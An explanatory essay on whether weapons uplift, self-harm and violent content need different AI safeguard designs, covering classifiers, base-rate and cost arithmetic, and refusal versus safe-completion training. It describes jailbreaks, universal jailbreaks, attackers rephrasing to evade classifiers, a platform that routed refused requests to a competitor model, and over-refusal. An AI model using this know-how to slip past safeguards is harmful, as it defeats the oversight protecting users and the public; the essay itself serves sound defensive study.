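# Whether Different Harm Categories Need Different Defensive Architectures in AI Systems

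## The three kinds of harm and the defences available

Companies that run AI chatbots use safeguards against harmful use. Some are habits the model learned in training. Others are separate programs, or people, that check the model's inputs and outputs. A system's defensive architecture consists of all these safeguards, what each one examines (a message, a conversation or an account), and what happens when it is triggered. The harms they are meant to prevent have little in common, and it is an open question whether such different harms need differently built defences or only different settings on one defence.

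A filter that worked from vocabulary would treat these three invented messages alike because all are about killing, but they need different responses. A biology student asks why inhaled anthrax is so much deadlier than anthrax caught through the skin. The model should answer, but it should refuse a follow-up about producing the organism in quantity. Someone writes late at night that they have let everybody down and keep thinking about killing themselves. They need a careful reply, and a bare refusal would be a failure. A novelist wants a scene in which a woman kills her brother-in-law in a boathouse. The model should write it, and the developer has reason to worry only if later messages turn to a real brother-in-law.

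### What falls under each harm

Weapons uplift means help that makes someone more able to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon than they would be without the model. A fact printed in any encyclopaedia therefore gives little uplift. The term covers mass-casualty weapons, so it excludes rifles. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public rulebook for how its models should behave, bars any steps for creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying such weapons, even for historical or informational purposes. The model should still confirm plain facts, such as that the United States regulates Ebola as a dangerous pathogen. Dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, are harder to handle. The Model Spec calls for neutral information without detailed instructions or calculations in these cases, but the boundary between facts and instructions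 is open to dispute.

A model can mishandle conversations about self-harm by giving information about methods or by responding badly to distress. In the first case, the harm is in the text itself, as it is with weapons. The second case is illustrated by one of OpenAI's examples, in which a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. Naming a shop counts as a violation because the answer ignores what the message implies. In another example, the model commits a violation by calling the topic uncomfortable and suggesting a different one. A detector that searched answers for forbidden content would probably not flag that reply.

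Violent content is the loosest of the three categories and covers four things: depiction (the boathouse scene, a gory film script), discussion of real events, threats, and planning. It also includes firearms and other conventional weapons. OpenAI permits extreme gore in artistic, historical, scientific and news contexts but forbids help with illicit plans. In one pair of its examples, two users ask for the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should refuse the user who wants to be sure of buying enough explosive, but do the calculation for the user who mentions no such purpose. The arithmetic is the same for both, so the decision depends on the user's stated intent rather than on the text of the answer. OpenAI also tells the model not to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

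The field has no standard boundaries between these categories. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy on eight government regulations and sixteen company policies, and separates violent acts, depictions of violence, weapons and self-injury. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that puts violent acts, conventional weapons and CBRN weapons in one class and self-harm in another, partly because its designers merged the twelve hazards of a public standard into broader classes so that each had enough training examples. *Opir* (2026), another classifier, puts firearm acquisition under violence and labels suicidal thoughts separately from requests for lethal means, an important distinction if the two need different replies. A published accuracy figure for "violence" may therefore cover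 murder mysteries, gun purchases or nerve agents, depending on the taxonomy.

### Where the defences act

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. For example, a developer can filter out documents on the more dangerous parts of pathogen research so that the model never learns that material.

After training, a developer can attempt unlearning, which adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to erase particular knowledge. Filtering and unlearning are both forms of capability removal, which aims to produce a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge however a user asks for it. This suits harms that depend on narrow, specialised information, but there is no obvious knowledge to delete that would prevent a clumsy answer to a despairing message.

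Training can also change what a model does with knowledge it keeps. The model can learn to refuse (a trained refusal) or to give as much of the answer as is safe and leave out the harmful detail (a safe completion). Self-harm calls for gentler training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on where and how its Claude models should respond to people in distress. Anthropic wanted to avoid a model that refuses to engage at all or misreads what the person means.

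The next group of defences acts on the exchange between user and model. An external classifier is a detector, separate from the model's own answer, that scores the exchange and can trigger an action. It may be a separate model that reads the text, or a probe, which is a small classifier that needs little compute and reads the protected model's internal activations (the values it computes while working on an answer). A guard model is a general-purpose external classifier that covers many harm categories at once. Other classifiers cover one domain, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do for weapons questions. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm. When a classifier flags an exchange, the company can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply, and it stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases. A flagged request can also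 be sent to a less capable model, which is called fallback.

Some harms become apparent only over a whole conversation, or several. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message can seem harmless alone and still belong to a worrying pattern. Automated systems flag the activity, and trained staff then review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Anthropic also looks for patterns of cyber misuse, using what it calls hierarchical summarisation. Software summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse across the account.

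The account is also the last place where a developer can act. OpenAI can disable it, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. When it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

### How developers test a safeguard

Red-teaming is paying or inviting people to try to break a safeguard in order to measure how well it works. Red-teamers usually look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

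A detector's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Suppose 1,000 messages include 10 harmful ones, and a classifier flags 9 of those 10 along with 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is about 5%. A stricter setting generally raises both. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, depends on these two rates and on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful.

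Over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is similar to a false positive. Developers track it because each case is a small failure of the product. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) reports that the company cut unnecessary refusals by 45% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet by encouraging safe, helpful answers to ambiguous prompts.

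### One filter for everything

The content filter in Microsoft's Foundry cloud platform is an example of a shared design. One system of classification models grades text as safe, low, medium or high in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The customer can choose a threshold for each category. By default, Microsoft sets all four at medium and applies them to both the user's prompt and the model's output. When a text reaches a threshold, the service blocks the request and returns an error that identifies the category.

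Of the three invented messages, the anthrax question should count as safe under Microsoft's definitions, because the safe level includes violence-related terms in scientific and educational contexts. The boathouse murder should be rated low, since that level covers fictional violence without glorification, though a graphic version could be rated medium. The message from the person in despair would probably be rated medium, where Microsoft places desires and wishes about suicide. At the default setting, the filter would therefore allow the student's and novelist's messages but block the one from the person who most needs a reply. What that person sees next depends on how the application's developer handles the error.

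A customer could let the despairing message through by raising the self-harm threshold to high, but this would also let through some requests for self-harm instructions and some bullying that incites people to hurt themselves, because the medium band contains those too. This is partly because the simplified scale merges levels 4 and 5 of the 0 to 7 scale that Microsoft's underlying text classifier uses. Wishes for self-harm sit at level 4 and direct instructions at level 5, so a customer working with the full scale could set the threshold between them. The medium band for violence similarly mixes neutral references to the Holocaust or to a known mass shooting with instructions for attacking people.

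Microsoft's content filter has no separate category for weapons uplift. It puts weapons under violence and defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. That measure suits gore or abuse, which can upset the reader. It suits laboratory protocols poorly, because a protocol can look dull and still help someone cause harm months later. The filter would presumably still give an openly violent request a high severity score, but it has little to detect in a dry technical question about a pathogen. The models behind the filter may also be trained to refuse harmful requests.

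### What "a different architecture" could mean

Saying that a harm needs a different architecture from a shared filter like this one can mean at least five things: it needs different thresholds, different policy text, a different unit of judgement, a different action when something is flagged, or different components. A harm may need one of these changes but not another, and the changes needed may vary between harms.

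The mildest way to treat harm categories differently is to set a different threshold for each. The developer keeps the same detector and changes the cut-off, as Microsoft's customers already can. If that were enough, developers would need careful configuration rather than separate architectures. The example of the despairing message suggests that this approach is limited, because a threshold can separate cases only if they receive different scores.

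Policy text is the written standard that a model or classifier applies. OpenAI has one Model Spec with distinct rules for weapons, gore and self-harm, and *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added further principles for users aged 13 to 17. There is some evidence that category-specific text helps a detector. Zeng and colleagues gave an AI judge separate grading instructions for each of 314 risk categories. Its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.69 in earlier work that used one fixed set of instructions. The two figures come from different studies, so the gap is only suggestive. Their scheme also gave full marks to any refusal, so it did not distinguish a curt refusal to a suicidal user from a kind one.

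The unit of judgement is whatever the defence evaluates before it acts, such as a single message, the conversation so far, or everything an account has done this month. A single message may be enough to recognise a request for a dangerous protocol, but it is usually not enough to recognise a growing fixation on a former colleague, and adjusting the threshold for single messages will not change this. Microsoft does not store prompts or completions for content filtering, which is good for privacy but leaves the filter without a record of what the same person asked last week.

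Even within one company, the response to a flagged conversation already depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI tells its models never to change or quit a conversation about mental health. But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when a user appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has said it does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, whereas human moderators review threats to other people and may contact law enforcement. A user who talks about killing a partner and then themselves falls under both sets of rules, so someone has to decide in advance which set takes priority.

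The strongest and most expensive version of separate defences uses different components for different harms, such as a classifier trained for one harm, a model with one field of knowledge removed, or a review team with clinical training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that different aspects of behaviour often require different training techniques and have different failure modes. This gives only some support to separate components, because several techniques can shape the same model. Testing is more clearly divided by type of harm. Anthropic checks self-harm responses against its usage policy in a range of scenarios, including long conversations. For CBRN weapons, it works with government and industry partners to measure how much capability a model would add, and then assesses its safeguards against specific threat models.

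## How base rates, legitimate use and severity change what a defence must do

If a harm is rare enough, a detector with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. Requests for weapons uplift are probably far rarer than conversations about suicide, so error rates that make most flags correct for suicide may leave most flags wrong for weapons uplift.

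### From base rate to precision

Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Of all the cases that pass through a detector, a share πr is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)f is harmless but flagged anyway. Precision is the harmful flagged share divided by everything flagged:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that one exchange in a million is a real attempt to get weapons uplift. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful exchanges (r = 0.9) and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones (f = 0.0005) would flag about 556 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it caught, a precision of about 0.18%.

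The base rate for suicide risk is much higher. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At that base rate, for every 100 million weekly users, the same classifier would correctly flag 135,000 people and wrongly flag about 50,000, a precision of about 73%. If the false-positive rate rose to 1%, it would wrongly flag about a million people, and precision would fall to about 12%.

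Only one of these inputs, the 0.15%, comes from data, and OpenAI calls it an initial estimate that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. The recall, the two false-positive rates and the one-in-a-million figure are assumptions.

A classifier failure at Anthropic provides some real-world evidence about the base rate of weapons misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers failed to run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used one of its models to check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff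 read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

If one exchange in a million had been harmful, there would have been about 133 harmful exchanges, and a check with 90% recall would have found about 120. One in a million therefore looks too high for this group. But the group consisted of contractors doing paid tasks, so its rate may differ from the general public's, and nobody knows what the check missed. A single determined person could also add dozens of harmful exchanges in a week, so a long period with few or none doesn't reliably predict the next month.

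The two base rates also use different units, exchanges in one case and weekly users in the other. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, a broader definition. At that base rate the classifier's precision is 47% rather than 73%. False flags also accumulate for each user. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of messages at random, someone who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. Per user, f is then 5%, and precision drops below 3%. Real errors probably cluster on particular people, so precision would be higher than this, but a developer still can't apply an error rate measured on messages to users.

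### Who gets the false flags

The false-positive rate depends partly on who the users are and how much of their harmless traffic resembles the harmful kind. Suppose that 0.1% of traffic is advanced biology from working scientists, and that a weapons classifier flags 40% of this and only 0.01% of everything else. The average false-positive rate is 0.05%, as in the example above, but the biologists would run into the filter regularly while most people would never notice it.

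Anthropic seems to have accepted some loss of legitimate use. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that older models fell well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that the company can no longer be sure of this for its current models. Anthropic therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions, even though the same knowledge may lead to a vaccine. One way to reduce this loss is to exempt users the company has vetted. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), one large life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions from the weapons classifiers.

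Messages that resemble those of people at risk of self-harm also come from grieving people, nurses, and parents worried about a child. A false flag does them little harm if it only makes the reply gentler. Violence is the hardest of the three categories to screen without false flags, because thrillers, war reporting, history homework and games presumably account for nearly all of the traffic that contains violent language. A detector that treated such language as harmful would therefore flag a lot of text, most of it harmless.

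### When blocking is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't by itself make blocking wrong. Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful, given the base rate and whatever the classifier has found. Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless request, and L the expected loss from answering a harmful one. L already allows for the chance that the answer leads nowhere. Blocking costs (1 − p)c on average and answering costs pL, so blocking is better when pL > (1 − p)c. Rearranged, the rule is to block when

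p > c / (c + L)

If L equals c, the developer should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If L is 99 times c, a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify blocking a request. In the weapons example, where p averages 0.18% among flagged requests, blocking them as a group is justified once L is more than about 556 times c.

Checking whether L is that large takes some conversion, because the published estimates concern whole attacks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that the attack spreads, and the number of deaths if it does.

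Righetti's baseline is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. The estimate rises to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI systems help with operational planning and raise by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. This increase adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti equates to roughly $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year.

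The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about a broader event, any human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. In both exercises, the estimated risk starts low and rises about five- to sevenfold once AI reaches certain abilities. Using COVID-19 as a benchmark, Anthropic similarly argues that the expected harm is substantial even if few people ever attempt an attack, citing an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States a total of about $16 trillion.

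If all AI services together handle a trillion exchanges a year, a million of them are harmful, and each harmful one contributes equally to Righetti's $100 billion, then the loss per harmful exchange, L, is $100,000. If a wrongful block costs the user $10 in time and annoyance, the threshold for blocking, c/(c + L), is about 0.01%. A flagged request has a 0.18% chance of being harmful, which is well above that threshold. Over a year, the classifier would wrongly block 500 million exchanges, at a cost of $5 billion, and prevent about $90 billion in expected losses. Under these assumptions, blocking would be the right policy even though more than 99% of the people blocked would have done nothing wrong.

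Even a huge L does not justify every filter. With f at 1%, the filter would wrongly block ten billion requests, at a cost of $100 billion, which is more than it would save. Averages can also mislead, because some flagged requests are much more suspicious than others, and the rule strictly applies to each request separately. The developer should lower the classifier's cut-off until the least suspicious request it still blocks has a probability of harm equal to c/(c + L).

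At 0.18% precision, a human reviewer would have to read about 557 flagged exchanges to find one harmful one, so human review is slow and expensive even where automatic blocking makes sense. By February 2026, Anthropic was putting less emphasis on after-the-fact monitoring for weapons because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. Low precision may be part of the reason.

### When there is a third option

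So far the rule assumes that a block does no harm to the person who sent a harmful request. That is reasonable for someone seeking a weapon. For someone thinking about suicide it is plainly wrong, because an abrupt refusal may leave them worse off. Let H be the harm that a block does to a person at risk. Blocking now costs pH + (1 − p)c on average, and it beats an ordinary answer only when

p > c / (c + L − H)

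If H is as large as L, blocking is never the better choice, however certain the detector is.

The system could also give a supportive answer, which responds to the distress and leaves out anything dangerous. Let m be the harm that remains when a person at risk gets this answer, and a the annoyance to someone who didn't need it. A supportive answer is better than an ordinary one when p > a/(a + L − m). It is better than a block at every value of p if m < H and a < c.

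With invented values of L = 100, H = 60, c = 5, m = 10 and a = 1, the simple rule would have the system block from a probability of 4.8%. Counting the harm of the block raises this threshold to 11%. A supportive answer becomes worthwhile at 1.1%, and from there on it is better than blocking. This assumes that the supportive answer works. If the model handles distress badly, m may be close to H or even above it, and the advantage over blocking shrinks or disappears.

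The detector with 12% precision, which looked poor earlier, could therefore be adequate for self-harm. It flags about seven people wrongly for each one it flags correctly. Those seven lose very little if a flag only makes the reply gentler, but that is far too many errors if a flag leads to closing the account or sending the police. The precision a detector needs depends on what a flag triggers, so one self-harm classifier might reasonably have a low threshold for changing the reply and a much higher one for anything drastic. OpenAI takes a mild action of this kind when it reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models.

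Weapons requests also allow two responses between full compliance and refusal: safe completion and fallback. Both reduce c because the biologist still gets some help. Reducing m is harder. A general account of how a disease spreads probably leaves little residual harm, but a laboratory protocol with a few steps missing may leave a lot, because a patient attacker can look for the missing steps in other conversations.

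### The opponent and the location of the harm

Anthropic considers likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation when it assesses a harm. This list covers base rate and severity well, but it omits whether someone is trying to defeat the safeguard and whether the harm lies in the text of an answer or somewhere else, both of which affect the choice of defence.

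An attacker can lower recall, which the precision formula treats as fixed, by rephrasing blocked requests. With r = 0.9 and independent attempts, ten tries give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But a single answer may be of little use. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is a long and complex process. If an attacker needs 30 answers and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through, they will need about 300 attempts, of which about 270 will trigger the classifier. A system that counts flags by account should detect the attacker long before they have all 30 answers.

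A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, since recall then falls towards zero for most or all of the questions. This is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact. The argument depends on the attacker needing sustained help, and Anthropic admits it can't be confident of this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few bottlenecks, and a single conversation could be enough to get past one.

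Users can also persist across accounts. Anthropic describes a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude from regions the company does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. Any defence that counts flags per account is weaker if accounts are easy to replace.

A person in despair usually isn't trying to evade safeguards, but their messages are hard to classify because people hint, joke, or take an hour to say what they mean. OpenAI found that when self-harm content got past its blocks, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity, and the company responded by tuning its thresholds. A fix for this kind of measurement error should last longer than a fix for a jailbreak, because generally nobody is trying to get around it. The exception is a vulnerable user who wants information about self-harm methods and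 keeps rephrasing the request until the model provides it.

Most users who ask for violent content are writing or studying something, some are venting anger, and a very few are planning an attack and have a strong reason to pose as novelists. Harmful requests in biology can also be well disguised. Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because capable ones keep their requests plausible. Some actors may not even know that they are working on weapons. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, and most of them believed that their work was basic or defensive science.

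What a safeguard has to examine depends on where the harm lies. For weapons, the harm is mostly in the information, so a classifier can look for it in the model's answer. For self-harm, much of it is in the interaction, including the effect of a long conversation on the person. For violence, it is mostly in the person's intent, which may not be detectable in any single answer.

In one of Anthropic's cases involving military goods, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, apparently for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that such work is hard to catch because each request, such as a supplier lookup or a tender document, looks ordinary on its own.

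OpenAI has built methods for recognising risk that only becomes clear over several messages. It has applied them so far to self-harm and harm to others, and may explore them for biology later. That order makes sense if the harm in biology is mostly in the text itself, but context can matter there too. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible. The science alone would not have shown whether the aim was a vaccine or a weapon, and the company was worried partly because the work would take place at a military research institute.

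### Weak inputs

L is the input most open to challenge. In the weapons calculation, blocking stops being worthwhile if L falls from $100,000 to about $5,600, an 18-fold drop. Informed people disagree by more than that. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that the median biorisk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave them 0.01%. Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths with AI assistance runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

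Estimates for new weapons are even less precise. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers well-resourced groups that might try to build a weapon worse than COVID-19. It puts the chance of an attempt at 1% to 10% for each such group, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance of use, once the weapon exists, at 5% to 20% per decade. The overall estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. Thezvi thinks even the highest estimate is too low, partly because the figure for use seems hard to reconcile with the history of accidental releases.

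Other critics also think the usual estimates understate the risk. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't get from text. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute study thought that AI would not match the top virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

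This much uncertainty makes any exact threshold hard to defend, but it doesn't make the rule useless. The rule uses the average of L over all the possibilities, so uncertainty about L isn't a reason to treat L as small. If L is equally likely to be $1,000 or $200,000, its average is about $100,000 and blocking is still right. The drawback is that the largest and least certain estimates dominate the decision. A sceptic who gives them almost no weight will reach a different answer, and there is no data that would settle the disagreement.

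A developer that can estimate the total danger from harmful exchanges can decide whether to block them without knowing their base rate, π. Let T be the total expected loss in a year with no blocking, V the number of harmless exchanges, r the share of the loss that blocking would prevent, f the share of harmless exchanges it would wrongly block, and c the loss from each wrongful block. Blocking is worthwhile when rT exceeds fVc, whatever the value of π. The developer does need π to decide how many reviewers to hire and what a flag implies about the person behind it. For self-harm and violence, those questions are more pressing than whether to block.

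Published data are of limited use for estimating base rates. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 succeeded, but such counts don't give the share of users who belong to a harmful class. Published rates can also be inaccurate. If a detector flags 0.15% of users and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true base rate is only about 0.06%, because most of the flags are errors. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers.

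L is also lower when the same help is available elsewhere, because it should include only the difference the model makes. In one trial in Anthropic's risk report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A group with only internet access scored 25%, and a group that also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, though every participant made critical errors. The loss from an unguarded model comes from the 38-point difference, since people could score 25% without it.

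Other AI models reduce L further. The developer of the covert research platform built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. If 90% of blocked attackers could get equally good help that way, L would fall from $100,000 to $10,000 and the threshold would rise to about 0.1%. Flagged requests, at 0.18%, would still be above it. If 95% could, flagged requests would fall just below the threshold, and blocking them would cost more than it saved.

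But every developer can reason this way. If each one leaves its model open because the others have, the help is available everywhere and each company's calculation looks correct. Anthropic therefore assesses both the risk that its own models add and the risk if the whole industry behaved as it does. Using the second figure for L makes sense if one company's safeguards encourage others to adopt them, but is harder to justify otherwise. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute study also expected collective measures to lower the risk. They put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights closed and guarded against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders.

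### The three harms compared

In the table below, OpenAI's 0.15% is the only measured base rate. The other entries are judgements from the evidence and arguments above.

| Property | Weapons uplift | Self-harm | Violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Very low; one in a million exchanges is an assumption and may be too high | About 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Depictions are common; real plans are presumably very rare |
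| Legitimate use that looks similar | A small share of traffic, concentrated among working scientists | Grief, clinical work, worry about someone else | Nearly all of it, including fiction, news, history and games |
| Severity of one miss | Usually nothing, at worst a pandemic | Up to the death of the user | None for most fiction, several deaths for a real attack |
| Opponent | Persistent, and may hide the purpose | Usually a vulnerable person who is not attacking; sometimes one who keeps asking about methods | A mixture of writers, angry people and a few planners |
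| Where the harm lies | Mostly in the information, though intent matters for dual-use research | Mostly in the interaction, and in the information when someone asks about methods | Mostly in the person's intent |

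## Training the model to refuse or to answer in part

Training changes how the model itself answers, so the developer doesn't need a second system to read the exchange. The only extra computation at run time is the reasoning some models do about their rules before they reply. The same trained model has to serve every user, including the biologist, the novelist and the person in despair.

### How a model learns to refuse

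Before safety training, a language model has only learned to predict text, and it will attempt almost any request. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they pair prompts with ideal replies and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more probable. If the ideal reply to every prompt about bomb-making is a refusal, the model learns to refuse those requests and usually similar ones.

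Nobody can write an example for every situation, so developers go on to train the model on judgements of its replies. In the standard method, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each reply a score, R, that predicts those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If two replies have equal scores, people would be equally likely to pick either. If one scores 2 points higher, they would pick it about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then has the model write many replies, uses the reward model to score them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the compared pairs. Others replace the human judges with an AI model, or split a policy into clauses and score each reply against each one.

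A model trained on preferences learns which replies people like, but it isn't given the rule behind the choice. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which the company used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches the written policy directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that separates safe output from unsafe. OpenAI attaches the specification to the prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model that can see the specification discards the unsafe answers. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI removes the specification from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.

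In this pipeline, only the specification has to differ between harms, so OpenAI can treat privacy and weapons very differently without building a separate training system for each.

### The trouble with two options

All these methods can still teach a plain choice between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, argue that this makes models brittle, because they learn to judge the request and pay too little attention to the content of their answers. They gave o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, both asking for the same figures. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when it opened by bluntly asking how to do it. Neither version mentioned wanting to hurt anyone, so whether the user got the information depended only on the phrasing.

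An attacker can exploit this by describing a harmful project as coursework or security research and then moving from general discussion to specifics. In biology, a policy writer who can only choose between refusing and answering in full must either refuse most questions about viruses or accept that some answers will be dangerous.

### A reward for answering in part

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, keeps most of this pipeline but changes the reward. During fine-tuning, the model learns to either answer a harmless request directly, give a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, or decline with a reason and suggest something else.

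In reinforcement learning, a grader then gives each reply a safety score, s, between 0 and 1. A reply that follows the specification gets 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. The reply also gets a helpfulness score, h, between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two:

reward = h × s

A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering alternatives that serve the user's goals and well-being. When a full answer would lower s, the model does better by helping indirectly.

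Suppose a user asks about laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen. The invented scores below show how the reward ranks four possible replies.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete protocol | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with some borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

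The general explanation gets the higher reward, as intended, but only narrowly. If the grader gave the borderline reply 0.8 for safety, its reward would rise to 0.64 and training would favour it. Yuan and colleagues want the model to be as helpful as possible within the limits of the policy, but multiplying the two scores lets enough extra helpfulness make up for slightly lower safety. That may be reasonable for an overview of how burglars work. For weapons, OpenAI could prevent it by scoring any borderline detail as 0 for safety, which would be a stricter setting of the same reward.

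Scores also can't go below 0, so a complete weapons protocol earns the same score as a perfectly safe but useless reply. Severity affects scores between 0 and 1, but the formula can't distinguish a serious violation from a catastrophic one, and the case for strict weapons safeguards depends on that difference.

OpenAI also had to change its policy to suit the new reward. Its older rules on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse anything that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the revised rules, the model must consider whether its reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. A user can therefore get a broad overview of common car-theft methods, but no targeted or highly actionable help. Intent still counts, but only as a reason to refuse. Someone who says they want to blow up a building gets a refusal, even if the information they ask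 for is general enough to be allowed.

Some later methods act while the model is answering. SafeSteer adjusts the model's internal activations towards safe content for a particular harm category, which puts a category-specific component inside a shared model. The more conservative *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model refusing the same requests and is meant to make those refusals more explanatory and constructive.

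### How it compares with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by comparing two pairs of models. They trained the first pair for a controlled experiment. Both models were similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in the type of safety training. The second pair was two released models, o3 (refusal training) and GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions), which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. An AI grader marked every reply safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

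In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 higher on malicious ones. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5 being a stronger model. The controlled experiment is the better test of the method, and its results were more modest. Safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about level on harmless and malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

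In the controlled experiment, helpfulness scores on malicious prompts rose by more than one point. Some of this increase is built into the rubric, which scores a bare refusal as 1 and a refusal with safety information as 2. The gains were small on harmless and dual-use prompts, where the rubric inflates the result less.

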